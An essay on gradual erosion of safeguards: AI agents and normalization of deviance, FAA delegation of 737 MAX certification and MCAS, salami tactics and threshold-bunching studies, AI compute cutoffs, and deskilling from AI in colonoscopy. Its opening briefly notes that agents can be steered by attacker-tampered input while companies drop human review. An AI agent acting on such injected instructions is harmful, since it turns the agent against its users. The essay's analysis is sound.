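In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI agents, programs that use a language model to take actions such as sending messages or changing files. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) quotes the core of his argument. Language models do not follow instructions reliably, especially when an attacker has tampered with what they read, yet companies increasingly let their output trigger consequential actions. Usually nothing goes wrong, and companies then relax their guard or drop human review because "it worked last time", mistaking the absence of a successful attack for good security. Willison, a software developer, had long worried that nobody would take the weakness seriously until it caused enough economic harm to make headlines.

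The comparison with the shuttle is imperfect because NASA had a written requirement that its engineers could see they were breaking, while a company may never have decided how much an agent should do without approval. Such a company has no standard to depart from and would first need to write one. Some relaxation of supervision may also be justified as models and their safeguards improve. Studies of how people use agents would be needed to show whether they are in fact supervising them less.

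In another respect, agents are harder to judge than the O-rings were. Hot gas could damage an O-ring whatever the stakes, but a criminal may ignore a system until it handles enough money to be worth attacking. Months without an attack may show only that nobody has tried. A company that wants to give an agent more freedom would learn more by hiring people to attack it, with a limit on acceptable failures set before they start.

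## How aircraft certification passed to Boeing step by step

Standards can also slip when a regulator hands its work, a few tasks at a time, to the company it regulates. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify every new aircraft design before airlines can fly it, and over several decades it let manufacturers do more and more of that work. Two Boeing 737 MAX jets then crashed within five months, killing 346 people. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the House Transportation Committee's Democratic staff after an 18-month investigation, traces both the handover and the plane's design.

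### Who signs for the regulator

US law lets the FAA delegate certification work to qualified outsiders, and the agency has done so for more than half a century. Regulators in other countries do it too. Each extension came with a sensible reason:

| Step | What changed | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2005 | The FAA appointed individual engineers, many of them employed by manufacturers, to inspect and test on its behalf | The agency had limited staff, and the manufacturers' engineers knew the product |
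| Rule of 2005, in full use by 2009 | Companies could choose and manage their own representatives under an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) | One standard system would be easier to oversee and would free the FAA for riskier designs |
| From 2012 | Congress told the FAA to work with industry on certification, and the agency set out to expand ODA | FAA offices interpreted the rules inconsistently |
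| 2017 | The FAA reorganized its certification service | Approvals would be faster and more predictable, and the agency would manage risk better |

Before the 2005 rule, an engineer who signed for the FAA dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. Under ODA, Boeing appointed and managed the roughly 1,500 employees who did this work, known as authorized representatives. They communicated with the FAA's specialists through Boeing managers, partly so that the specialists would get fewer questions. By 2019 the FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 24 engineers, about one for every 60 representatives.

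The FAA meant to hand over routine, well-understood items and keep whatever was new or critical to safety. That works only if someone at the agency can tell which items are new.

### From 28 plans to 79

A certification plan describes how a manufacturer will show that part of a design meets the rules. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 plans to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it approved the plane, the FAA had delegated 79 of 91, raising Boeing's share from 32% to 87%.

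After the crashes, the FAA set up the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) put the initial share at about 40%, so it still more than doubled. The panel also observed that the FAA did not seem to widely delegate acceptance of such plans elsewhere.

Some of the last approvals the FAA delegated to Boeing concerned the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the plane's nose down without any command from the pilots. In April 2015 the FAA said it would keep the approval of one safety analysis covering MCAS, but in December 2016 it accepted Boeing's latest version and delegated the approval. In January 2017 it rejected a second analysis because some information needed correcting, and at the same time let Boeing approve its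 own corrections. The FAA certified the plane two months later.

### How MCAS grew

Boeing gave the MAX larger engines than the previous 737 and had to mount them higher and further forward. In some conditions this made the nose tend to rise, which can lead to a stall, in which the wings lose lift. MCAS countered this tendency by moving the horizontal stabilizer, an adjustable surface on the tail.

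The first version of MCAS worked only at high speeds and in maneuvers that airline passengers would not normally experience, and could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. Test pilots then found that the plane handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds. On March 30, 2016, Boeing managers approved a redesign that worked at lower speeds too and could move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees.

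The finished version of MCAS could activate repeatedly and relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle at which the wing met the air. Boeing had earlier put a milder form of the system on a military tanker. That version used at least two sensors, moved the stabilizer only once per activation, and let pilots switch it off by pulling back on the stick.

The redesign did not lead to a full new safety assessment. According to JATR, neither the certification plans nor the preliminary safety assessment covered the expansion to low speeds. About three hours after the managers approved the redesign, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA for permission to delete MCAS from the flight manual. The FAA official agreed without knowing about the redesign. The House Transportation Committee could not determine whether the pilot had known about it.

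On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to raise it, and the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, the same kind of failure brought down Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, killing 157.

### Why a fourfold increase looked small

The change from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees was a fourfold increase, but it drew little attention because people compared MCAS with the Speed Trim System, which already moved the stabilizer automatically on the previous 737. Boeing described MCAS as an addition to that system.

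It was technically accurate to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. But Boeing employees had settled on that description in 2013 after noting that emphasizing a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact". A main goal of the MAX program was to let pilots of the previous 737 switch to the new plane without simulator training. By 2016 the redesign of MCAS was a revision to an addition to an existing system. Certification of the MAX produced 88 issue papers, which examine particular features of a plane, and none was about MCAS.

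The regulations also required a comparison with the previous model. The MAX was the twelfth derivative of a plane the FAA had first certified in 1967. Under the FAA's Changed Product Rule, a company that modifies an approved design has to account for what it has changed and what those changes affect. Boeing's 2012 submission listed 201 significant changes from the previous 737. A later derivative can in turn be compared with the MAX, so the baseline rolls forward one model at a time. The JATR panel concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rule, and that it worked for separate changes but dealt poorly with their cumulative effects.

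The rule required a significantly changed plane to meet current regulations unless an exception applied, and in July 2012 the FAA found that the MAX was a significant change. Boeing then applied for several exceptions from regulations issued after 1967. It argued, for instance, that a modern system for alerting the crew to faults would have a major effect on pilot training, and the MAX went into service without one.

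Comparing the MAX with the 1967 plane instead would have revealed more accumulated change, but probably not the flaw in MCAS. Finding that flaw meant examining how the software, sensor, pilots and other controls would interact when the sensor failed. The rule did not require an analysis of every interaction across the aircraft.

### Delegation, concealment and design

Flying became much safer in the decades when the FAA delegated more. In August 2018 the agency reported that US commercial aviation deaths per 100 million passengers had fallen by 95% in 20 years. From 2010 to 2018, US airlines had one passenger death. This is good evidence that delegation did not make flying dangerous in general.

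The number of deaths on US airlines is much weaker evidence about the MAX. It mostly reflects planes designed years earlier, and both MAX crashes happened to foreign airlines, so neither changed it. In May 2019, two months after the second crash, the FAA's acting head could still tell foreign regulators, "We've had one fatality."

The FAA had also grounded another Boeing plane developed under ODA, the 787, after battery failures in 2013. The National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing's safety assessment of the battery was incomplete and that the FAA had failed to notice. The committee investigated only Boeing's ODA program, although four US manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft in 2018, according to FAA data. Without a comparison between the manufacturers, it is hard to tell how much of the trouble with the two planes came from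 delegation and how much from Boeing.

JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists production pressure, faulty design assumptions and a culture of concealment among the main factors the committee identified. The evidence of concealment includes Boeing's handling of a 2012 simulator test, in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing cited the test repeatedly in internal documents from 2015 to 2018 but never told the FAA about it. No specific FAA rule required Boeing to do so.

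Boeing denies hiding MCAS. It told the committee that it had disclosed the system to the FAA many times, described it as new, and shown FAA staff the expanded version during flight tests. A 2020 report by the Transportation Department's inspector general partly supports Boeing's account. Courthouse News reported that FAA staff involved in flight testing knew about the changes to MCAS, but the engineers responsible for certifying the plane did not. Part of the failure was therefore poor communication within the FAA, which keeping more of the certification work there would not have fixed.

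House Republicans put more weight on mistaken assumptions. In a statement carried by the trade journal AJOT, two of their committee leaders said the FAA had followed its process, but that the agency and Boeing now had to re-examine the assumptions behind their decisions. In 2021, the Department of Transportation's inspector general's office agreed that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process. It also found that the FAA had significantly misunderstood MCAS and that ODA did not make Boeing's representatives independent enough.

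Delegation alone doesn't explain the crashes, since it wasn't the reason for the single sensor or the production schedule, but it probably made those mistakes harder to catch. In December 2015, one of Boeing's authorized representatives emailed to ask whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, which is what happened in both crashes. The committee found that representatives had raised important issues inside Boeing without keeping the FAA adequately informed. Under the older system, a representative with this concern would have had a regular contact at the FAA, though we can't know whether they would have used it. The JATR panel believed that if FAA specialists had fully understood MCAS, they would probably have asked for an issue paper and discovered that the stabilizer could overpower the pilots' controls.

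### What the FAA took back and returned

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020, which requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA and gives the agency a say in who represents it inside a company.

The MAX-7, a smaller version of the plane, was the first major test of the stricter approach. The FAA (2026) approved it on August 3, 2026, after almost a decade of review. The agency had done or directly reviewed much of the work on flight controls and other new or critical features, and it required changes to the flight-control software and the crew-alerting system.

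The Changed Product Rule, which sets the baseline, has changed less. In 2021 the Department of Transportation's inspector general made 14 recommendations, and the FAA accepted them all. The first was to update the rule to deal with new technology and exceptions, and the inspector general's office still lists that recommendation as open.

Besides approving a design, the FAA issues an airworthiness certificate for each plane at the end of production. It had let Boeing issue these certificates on its behalf, but it took back this power as well, for the 737 MAX in 2019 and, because of production faults, for the 787 in 2022. In January 2024, a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in midair, and the FAA limited how many MAX planes Boeing could build.

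The agency has since reversed much of this in stages. In May 2025 it renewed Boeing's ODA for three years. From September 29, 2025, Boeing and the agency issued airworthiness certificates for some planes in alternating weeks (FAA, 2025). On July 17, 2026, the FAA (2026) said that both had found similar production quality and that Boeing could issue the certificates for all 737 MAX and 787 planes from July 20. The monthly production limit had also risen from 38 planes to 47 over the previous year, according to *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026).

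This sequence resembles the earlier handover, since each step looks modest beside the last. However, final checks on individual planes are meant to catch manufacturing faults, such as a missing bolt. The fault in MCAS was in its design, so a MAX built exactly as specified would have passed these checks. Returning them to Boeing therefore does not restore the arrangement that failed.

The FAA also tested Boeing before giving back the power to issue certificates. The two issued them in alternating weeks, so lax inspection at Boeing should have shown up as fewer faults found in Boeing's weeks than in the FAA's. But Boeing knew it was being compared, and the FAA's announcement gave no figures. Now that Boeing issues all the certificates, the comparison has ended. The FAA says it will continue its inspections and audits, but it could also have kept issuing certificates for a few weeks a year to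 check whether Boeing's standards were slipping.

### Which warning could have come first

The accident rate was too slow a signal and covered the wrong airlines. The share of certification plans that the FAA had delegated was available much sooner, and a trigger set at 50% would have fired before the MAX was approved. But delegation was normal across the industry, so a trigger based on the share alone could have fired for many sound aircraft too, and officials would have learned to ignore it.

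In November 2016, Boeing surveyed its authorized representatives about pressure from the company. Of those who responded, 39% perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. The committee later received the results from a whistleblower. The survey would have been more useful if the FAA had run it and decided beforehand what result would make it take certification work back from Boeing.

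Auditors and unions also gave warnings, but none of these obliged anyone to delay the plane. In October 2015 the inspector general reported that the FAA's oversight of ODA often turned up minor problems such as paperwork errors instead of serious risks. In February 2017, a month before the FAA certified the MAX, three unions told the agency that audits after approval were unlikely to find unsafe features.

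The best safeguard may be a fixed baseline for each critical function. The FAA would record how much authority a function had when first reviewed, and would require a new assessment if that authority grew by, say, half. For MCAS, the threshold would have been 0.9 degrees of stabilizer movement. The redesign far exceeded that in March 2016, a year before certification, and Boeing's internal documents contained both the old figure and the new one.

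Even this rule would have worked only if Boeing had reported the change and the FAA had treated MCAS as critical. Picking the right number is also easier after two crashes. With 201 significant changes on the plane, the same rule might have required new assessments of many harmless ones.

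## Staying below a threshold on purpose

A rule requiring a new assessment at 0.9 degrees of stabilizer movement would have applied to the 2016 redesign of MCAS, partly because nobody at Boeing was trying to stay below that threshold. A company that knew the threshold could have stopped at 0.8 degrees and asked for more in the next model.

People who keep a harm below a threshold on purpose watch the threshold, so their behavior changes when a regulator moves it. Researchers can use that change to tell deliberate avoidance from coincidence. Many harms stay under a threshold by accident. For example, a doctor who prescribes an unnecessary antibiotic doesn't know how many prescriptions would alarm the health authorities, and would write the same prescription if the authorities halved their limit.

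### Salami tactics

Salami tactics are a way of reaching a large goal in small steps, none of them big enough to provoke a response. Maass's *Salami Tactics* (2021) traces the name to at least the late 1940s, when the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi claimed to have beaten his rivals by getting them to abandon more and more of their own party, "cutting them off like slices of salami".

In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling explained the idea with a child whose parents say not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with bare feet in the water, then stands up, with no more of the body in the water than before. Then the child starts wading, going a little deeper each time, and soon the parents are calling out not to swim out of sight.

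A country whose only possible response is war has trouble deterring small intrusions. Suppose it would lose 50 units in a war and 2 from each intrusion. Fighting over the first intrusion makes no sense. After 25 intrusions, it has lost as much as it would have in a war, but it can't recover that by fighting over the next one, which would still take only 2. It might fight anyway to prevent the next 25 if it knew they were coming, so the intruder has good reason to make each intrusion look like the final one, or like a mistake.

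Schelling described how a country can probe a border by flying a plane over it and calling the flight an accident if anyone objects. If nobody does, the country continues or sends more planes, and the earlier flights become a precedent. A defender who objects to the thirteenth flight then has to explain how it differs from the twelfth. NASA's managers faced a similar difficulty with O-ring erosion, except that no opponent was choosing the size of the steps.

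The tactic can fail. Schelling thought the Soviet Union had used it in Cuba for a long time without realizing that American tolerance had a limit. Maass argues that salami tactics appeal most to governments when, among other conditions, retaliation would be damaging and the victim is unlikely to reverse the gain.

### Finding the pile below the line

Going slightly over a threshold often brings a much larger burden. In the United States, for example, a small charity can file a simplified tax form, but one whose income passes a limit has to file the full version. Marx (2024), in *Dynamic Bunching Estimation with Panel Data*, found that charities cluster just below that limit. Economists call this bunching, and they use the size of the cluster to estimate how many people or organizations are responding to the threshold.

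Kleven and Waseem, in *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, set out the standard method using Pakistani tax records. The researcher sorts the reported values into narrow bins and counts the cases in each. Leaving out the bins near the cutoff, the researcher fits a smooth curve, usually a polynomial, to the rest. The curve then gives the number of cases one would expect in the omitted bins if there were no cutoff. If *c* is the actual count in a bin and *ĉ* is the count the curve predicts, then

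excess = Σ (*c* − *ĉ*), summed over the omitted bins below the cutoff.

Suppose inspectors visit every factory that reports emitting 100 tons or more of some pollutant a year:

| Tons reported | Factories | Expected from the curve | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85–89 | 115 | 115 | 0 |
| 90–94 | 118 | 110 | +8 |
| 95–99 | 147 | 105 | +42 |
| 100–104 | 62 | 100 | −38 |
| 105–109 | 83 | 95 | −12 |
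| 110–114 | 90 | 90 | 0 |

There are 50 more factories than expected just below the 100-ton threshold and 50 fewer just above it. About a quarter of the 195 factories expected to report between 100 and 109 tons seem to have ended up below 100.

The calculation doesn't show how they stayed below the threshold. Some may have lied, and others may have installed filters, as the regulator wanted. Round numbers can also mislead, because people like to report them and legislators like to use them as cutoffs. Kleven and Waseem corrected for this by measuring the pile-ups at similar round numbers where no tax rate changed.

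A charity that holds its income down this year will probably be smaller next year too, so a long-standing cutoff distorts the distribution well away from the line, including the part used to fit the curve. This problem, which Marx identified, matters more for creeping harms. Marx followed the same charities over time and found that the cutoff had permanently slowed the growth of some. Others approached the line and then dropped out of the data, probably because they filed late or not at all. This effect was at least as large as the bunching, and a count of reported values would miss it.

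### Blue-sky days in China

From 2000, China required 113 cities to publish a daily air pollution index based on readings the cities reported themselves. A day that scored 100 or less counted as a "blue-sky day", and the number of these days affected how the central government graded each city and its officials.

Ghanem and Zhang (2013), in *Effortless Perfection*, obtained the confidential pollutant concentrations behind the index for 2001–2010. They looked for a sudden drop in the number of readings at the cutoff, which is stronger evidence of false reporting than a pile-up below it. A city can honestly produce a pile-up by closing factories for a few days. But the weather also affects pollution, so no city can control the air precisely enough to land just under the line again and again. Honest readings should therefore thin out smoothly across it. The test statistic is

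θ = ln *f*₊ − ln *f*₋

where *f*₊ and *f*₋ are the densities of readings just above and just below the cutoff. If readings are half as common just above the line, θ is ln 0.5, or about −0.69.

For PM10, the coarse particles that caused most of the bad days, 61 cities (55%) had a statistically significant drop at the cutoff. Chance alone would produce five or six. Beijing, Tianjin and Chongqing were among the 61, but Shanghai was not. When Ghanem and Zhang moved the cutoff to arbitrary values, the drops essentially disappeared. The regulations also made cheating easy, since a daily PM10 average needed only 12 hours of valid data and officials could blame faulty equipment for the missing hours.

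As a check, the researchers also tested sulfur dioxide readings, which officials had little reason to falsify because the pollutant caused fewer than 10% of the bad days. Even so, 26 cities (23%) showed a drop at the threshold. Either some cities were also adjusting those readings or the test raises too many false alarms. The test can also miss cheating, because a city that subtracted the same amount from every reading would shift the distribution without creating a drop.

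A later paper, *A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation* (Ghanem, Shen and Zhang, 2020), estimated that Beijing had manipulated about 208 blue-sky days over the decade. The other cities with ten years of data averaged 94, or roughly nine a year. Nine days a year would be easy to overlook, especially since a typical false reading was probably close to the true one.

### Mergers too small to report

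Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a large merger must notify the US antitrust agencies and wait before completing it. In 2001 Congress raised the size threshold for this requirement from about $10 million to $50 million, without changing which mergers were legal.

Wollmann (2019), in *Stealth Consolidation*, used the change to test whether companies had been responding to the old threshold. He compared mergers that had become exempt with larger ones that companies still had to report, and within each group he compared mergers between competitors with other mergers. A general merger boom would have increased mergers in all four groups. If fear of investigation had been holding competitors back, only exempt mergers between competitors should have jumped, and they did. Investigations of the newly exempt deals fell almost to zero. In the paper's online appendix (2018),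 Wollmann puts the increase at 324 additional mergers between competitors a year, affecting roughly $50 billion to $60 billion of output over ten years.

Many of these companies may simply have been small, with no larger plan, so this isn't quite salami tactics. Wollmann also didn't look for bunching below $50 million, because the round number made that impractical. His data contained 293 deals at exactly $50 million, compared with 5 to 10 in each nearby $100,000 range. But Kepler, Naiker and Stewart concluded in *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021) that some companies do manipulate deals to avoid scrutiny.

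Companies also seem to have become more secretive. *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers* (Wollmann, 2023) found that after the 2001 change, mergers with undisclosed prices rose by nearly 50% relative to those with published prices. Antitrust lawyers often warn clients that announcing an exempt deal can bring it to the agencies' attention. Wollmann's first study had to leave out deals without a price, so it probably missed more than half of the consolidation.

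Stapp (2019) accepted in *New Paper Reveals "Stealth" Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden* that the higher threshold had led to more mergers, but objected that nobody had shown they were harmful. Wollmann classified companies as competitors if they shared an industry code, and such codes are often far broader than a real market. Two funeral homes a thousand miles apart have the same code but don't compete. Some companies may also have merged because the paperwork had become cheaper. The agencies had blocked about 13 mergers a year before the change and 9 a year afterwards, too few to show whether enforcement had weakened.

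In a later paper, *How to Get Away with Merger*, Wollmann partly answered this objection by studying kidney dialysis, where patients usually need a clinic nearby and researchers can measure how they fare. Wollmann found that exempt mergers in that industry almost entirely escaped enforcement, increased concentration, and worsened care, as measured by hospitalizations and deaths. This is fairly convincing evidence of harm in dialysis, but it doesn't show how many of the other mergers did damage.

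### Pollution on unmonitored days

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lets many air monitors run only one day in six to save money, and it publishes the calendar a year ahead. A polluter or a local government that wants to look clean therefore knows on which days those monitors will run.

In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite measurements from 2001 to 2013 to check the other five days. Around monitors that ran one day in six, particle pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days, about the same as the difference between weekdays and weekends. There was no such gap around monitors that ran every day, and the gap disappeared when a one-day-in-six monitor closed. Little else in nature or business follows a six-day cycle, so the monitoring schedule is the most plausible cause.

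The gap exceeded 7% when a county's recent pollution had come close to the legal limit, and was almost zero when its air had been good. Local governments may have contributed to the gap. In 346 cities and metropolitan areas, officials were 10% more likely to issue a public warning, which asks residents to pollute less, on days when the monitors were running.

The air was cleaner on monitored days, so accurate readings could still give the wrong average. If pollution at ground level follows the satellite measure, a 1.6% gap makes the official average about 1.3% too low, and a 7% gap about 6% too low. These estimates are rough because the satellite passes over only once a day, at around 10:30 a.m., and measures the whole column of air above a site.

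### Making a threshold harder to game

Adding up related steps is the most direct answer to salami tactics. A merger agency could judge a company's tenth purchase of a local clinic together with the previous nine, and a contributor to Antitrust Chronicle's *Mergers as Monopolization* (2023) argues that some sequences of mergers deserve this scrutiny. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission resumed requiring companies that had pursued anticompetitive mergers to get its approval for further deals in the same market for at least ten years. The agency has to decide which steps belong together and keep records of all of them, including the harmless ones. It also has to choose the period over which to add them up. If the limit is 100 units a year, a company can take 99 every year, so a running total from a fixed date protects better against slow harms.

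An anti-structuring rule makes it an offense to arrange one's affairs to stay under a threshold. In the best-known example, US law forbids splitting up cash deposits to avoid the report that banks must file on any deposit above $10,000. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act also bans manipulating a deal's value to avoid notification. These rules don't change the threshold, but investigators have to prove a motive, and the 293 deals at exactly $50 million show that people arrive at suspicious-looking numbers for innocent reasons. A company that chooses an actually smaller deal because nobody will review it hasn't broken the rule.

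Graduated duties weaken the incentive to stay below a threshold by replacing one large jump with several small ones. A company might file a one-page notice at $10 million, answer more questions at $30 million and face a full review at $50 million. Small companies then have some paperwork to do, and the agency has more to read. A graduated approach also gives a defender options between doing nothing and going to war. In June 1945, for example, French troops occupied part of northern Italy against Allied plans, and President Truman got them to leave by cutting off their supplies.

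China's scoring system shows that a graded score can still reward staying just below a threshold if each day is judged as pass or fail. A city's air quality score rose steadily from 0 to 20 points as its share of blue-sky days rose from 30% to 85%, so the annual score had no sudden jump. But a day counted as blue-sky only if its index was 100 or lower, and each additional blue-sky day was worth about a tenth of a point. Grading cities on their average pollution would have removed the extra reward for lowering a reading from 101 to 100.

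Random inspections deter cheating better than the same number of visits on a published schedule. Suppose cheating saves a factory $1,000 a day. If inspectors come on a random day in six, a fine above $6,000 makes cheating unprofitable on average on any day. If the factory knows the date, it can cheat on the other five days without being fined, however large the fine is. The EPA chose a fixed cycle because random visits would have been harder to administer. Daily monitoring would have cost about $12 million a year more across some 600 sites, which seems cheap compared with the decisions based on the readings.

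Inspection also depends on who controls the monitors. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou tested more than 1,300 US monitors and found clusters in 14 metropolitan areas that tended to stop recording on days when local officials had forecast high pollution. Outside operators can help, but cities can try to win them over. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (2026) reports that Chinese cities signed contracts with the firms assigned to run their pollution monitors, and that recorded pollution then fell.

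A regulator could also keep the threshold secret, since companies can't bunch just below a threshold they don't know. But honest companies can't tell what they have to do, and determined ones can find the threshold by probing, as Schelling's intruder does. Secrecy also lets an agency relax its own standard without outsiders noticing. Schelling suggested that a defender who can't set clear limits might gain from a reputation for occasionally reacting to something small. That may work between rival powers, but a court would probably find it unfair if a regulator did it. A regulator can get much of the same benefit more fairly by publishing the duty and keeping only the choice of audits secret.

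### Cutoffs in AI rules

AI laws also set cutoffs, based on the computing power used to train a model, the developer's revenue or the number of users. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. A developer could stop training just short of that number, or divide the work into stages and argue that some of them don't count as training. To stay under a revenue cutoff, it could put the model in a smaller affiliated company.

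These predictions are based on incentives and on cases like mergers and air quality, not on findings about AI developers. Some of the behavior would be harmless or even welcome, such as training a smaller model than planned. However, better training methods get better results from the same computing power, so models that stay under a fixed threshold can still become more capable every year.

Bunching analysis would be a poor way to detect developers deliberately staying below compute thresholds. Kleven and Waseem could compare thousands of taxpayers near each cutoff, but only a few developers train models close to the highest compute thresholds, and outsiders often have to estimate how much computing power they used. An estimate that is off by a factor of two would blur any pile-up below the line. Wollmann's approach is more promising because legislators will probably move these cutoffs,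 and researchers could then see whether developers adjust their computing power to match. Researchers would need records of models both below and above the line, so developers would have to start filing short, confidential compute reports before the first change, for models starting at, say, a tenth of the cutoff.

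## Skills lost through routine AI assistance

People can lose a skill without anyone noticing, even when nobody is deliberately keeping the loss below the threshold for a response. Employers and schools mostly measure what people produce with AI tools, and that work can improve while people's ability to do it unaided declines.

Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of practice. People can also fail to acquire a skill at all, as when a student hands every exercise to a chatbot. To detect either, researchers have to measure unaided performance, which is how well a person does the task without the AI tool. They then have to compare it with the same person's earlier results to detect deskilling, or with the results of people who learned without AI to detect a skill never acquired.

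### How a good tool covers for a worse user

Suppose a doctor finds 80% of the growths in patients' bowels, and software flags half of those the doctor would have missed. The combined rate is 90%. If the doctor's unaided rate falls to 70%, the combined rate falls to 85%, so the clinic's records show only half the loss. If the software has meanwhile improved enough to flag two-thirds of the misses, the combined rate stays at 90% and the records show no decline.

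Let *u* be the share the doctor finds unaided and *a* the share of misses that the software catches. Then

assisted rate = *u* + (1 − *u*)*a*

and a fall in *u* lowers the assisted rate by only (1 − *a*) times as much. The better the tool, the less of the loss shows. This assumes that the doctor acts on every correct flag and searches just as carefully when the software is on.

People's own impressions are not a reliable check on how well they work without AI. In an experiment reported in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), participants who had used AI rated their success in a later round without it higher than the comparison group did, although they had not reliably done better. Those who scored higher with AI also tended to score lower without it (a correlation of −0.31 among 97 people).

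### Nineteen endoscopists in Poland

The most discussed evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes any adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and worked at four Polish centers. Zhou (2025) explains in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the centers introduced software that marks suspected growths in late 2021, and that after that the date of an examination determined whether the doctor used it. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after it (Zhou, 2025).

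The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After the researchers adjusted for recorded differences between patients and doctors, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower.

According to The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*, doctors using the AI software in the later period found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations (186 of 734). That rate was about 3 points higher than in examinations without AI during the same period, but about 3 points lower than before AI was introduced. Although each gap is small enough to be chance, they show how much a judgment about a tool can depend on the baseline.

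Yuichi Mori, the study's senior author, suggested that earlier trials might have overstated the benefit of AI if the doctors in their comparison groups had already lost skill by using it. Zhou replied that one would have to check whether those doctors had been exposed to AI in each trial.

Critics of the Polish study point out that the patients differed before and after AI was introduced. But the best-documented difference should have raised detection slightly rather than lowered it, because the share of women dropped from 62% to 55% and doctors find adenomas more often in men. Other differences may have gone unrecorded, and Zhou notes that it is unclear whether all the later patients had been randomly assigned to an examination without AI.

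The study also didn't report withdrawal time, which is how long the doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera out. Doctors who were busier that winter might have hurried and missed more. Doctors might also have hurried because they had got used to the software's help, in which case shorter inspections would be part of the harm.

Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, add that the secondary outcomes did not significantly decline, which they find hard to reconcile with real skill loss. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because the average number of adenomas found per examination fell 20%, from 0.54 to 0.43, about the same as the fall in the detection rate, and only just missed statistical significance. The number of advanced adenomas held steady, at 0.062 and 0.063 per examination, but they are so rare that the study could not have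 ruled out a fall of nearly half.

The doctors may have searched less actively. They had an average of 28 years' experience, so they are unlikely to have forgotten in three months what an adenoma looks like. An earlier eye-tracking study found that viewers' eyes traveled less across colonoscopy footage when detection software was running. This change of habit could harm patients just as much as lost skill, but it might also reverse faster.

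### Two colonoscopy studies that found no decline

Mori also helped lead a Norwegian trial, published in June as *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The outcome was the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one growth of 5 mm or more, a measure that doesn't require a laboratory test.

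| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| All 13 | 29.7% | 31.5% | 30.0% |

The researchers had expected doctors to learn to see more by using the software. It helped the less experienced group while it was on, but neither group's unaided performance changed significantly from the first phase to the last. For all 13 doctors together, the confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of about 4 points to a rise of about 2, which is fairly good evidence against a lasting loss as large as the Polish one. For the experienced doctors alone, who most resemble those in Poland, the interval still includes a fall of about 5 points.

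The trial had no group that never used AI. The less experienced doctors performed their final examinations about 17 months after their first, on average, and the practice in between might have improved their detection rate. They could therefore have missed some learning even if their rate stayed flat. The experienced doctors got no measurable benefit from the software, perhaps because they paid little attention to it, and people who don't rely on a tool are unlikely to lose skill by using it.

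Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the deskilling could be real but temporary, which would reconcile the two results. The Polish doctors were using AI on some patients while researchers measured their work on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it.

A longer study casts some doubt on that explanation. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) followed one center from 2021 to 2023, with the software installed in half of its endoscopy units. As in Poland, the study measured doctors' unaided work while AI was also in use, but detection without AI didn't decline. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of examinations before the software was installed got better at unaided detection, while the rest showed no significant change. Three years of ordinary practice could have offset a loss here too, and the analysis covered only 4,712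 of the 18,962 patients who had a colonoscopy.

Sánchez (2026) reviewed AI in clinical reasoning in *Augmentation or erosion?*. The review's only evidence of lost unaided skill was the Polish study, and Sánchez rated such evidence as no more than a signal. Together, the Polish, Norwegian and single-center results make a large, permanent loss of skill in colonoscopy look unlikely. A smaller loss, or one that lasts only while doctors use the software, remains possible.

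### After ten minutes with a chatbot

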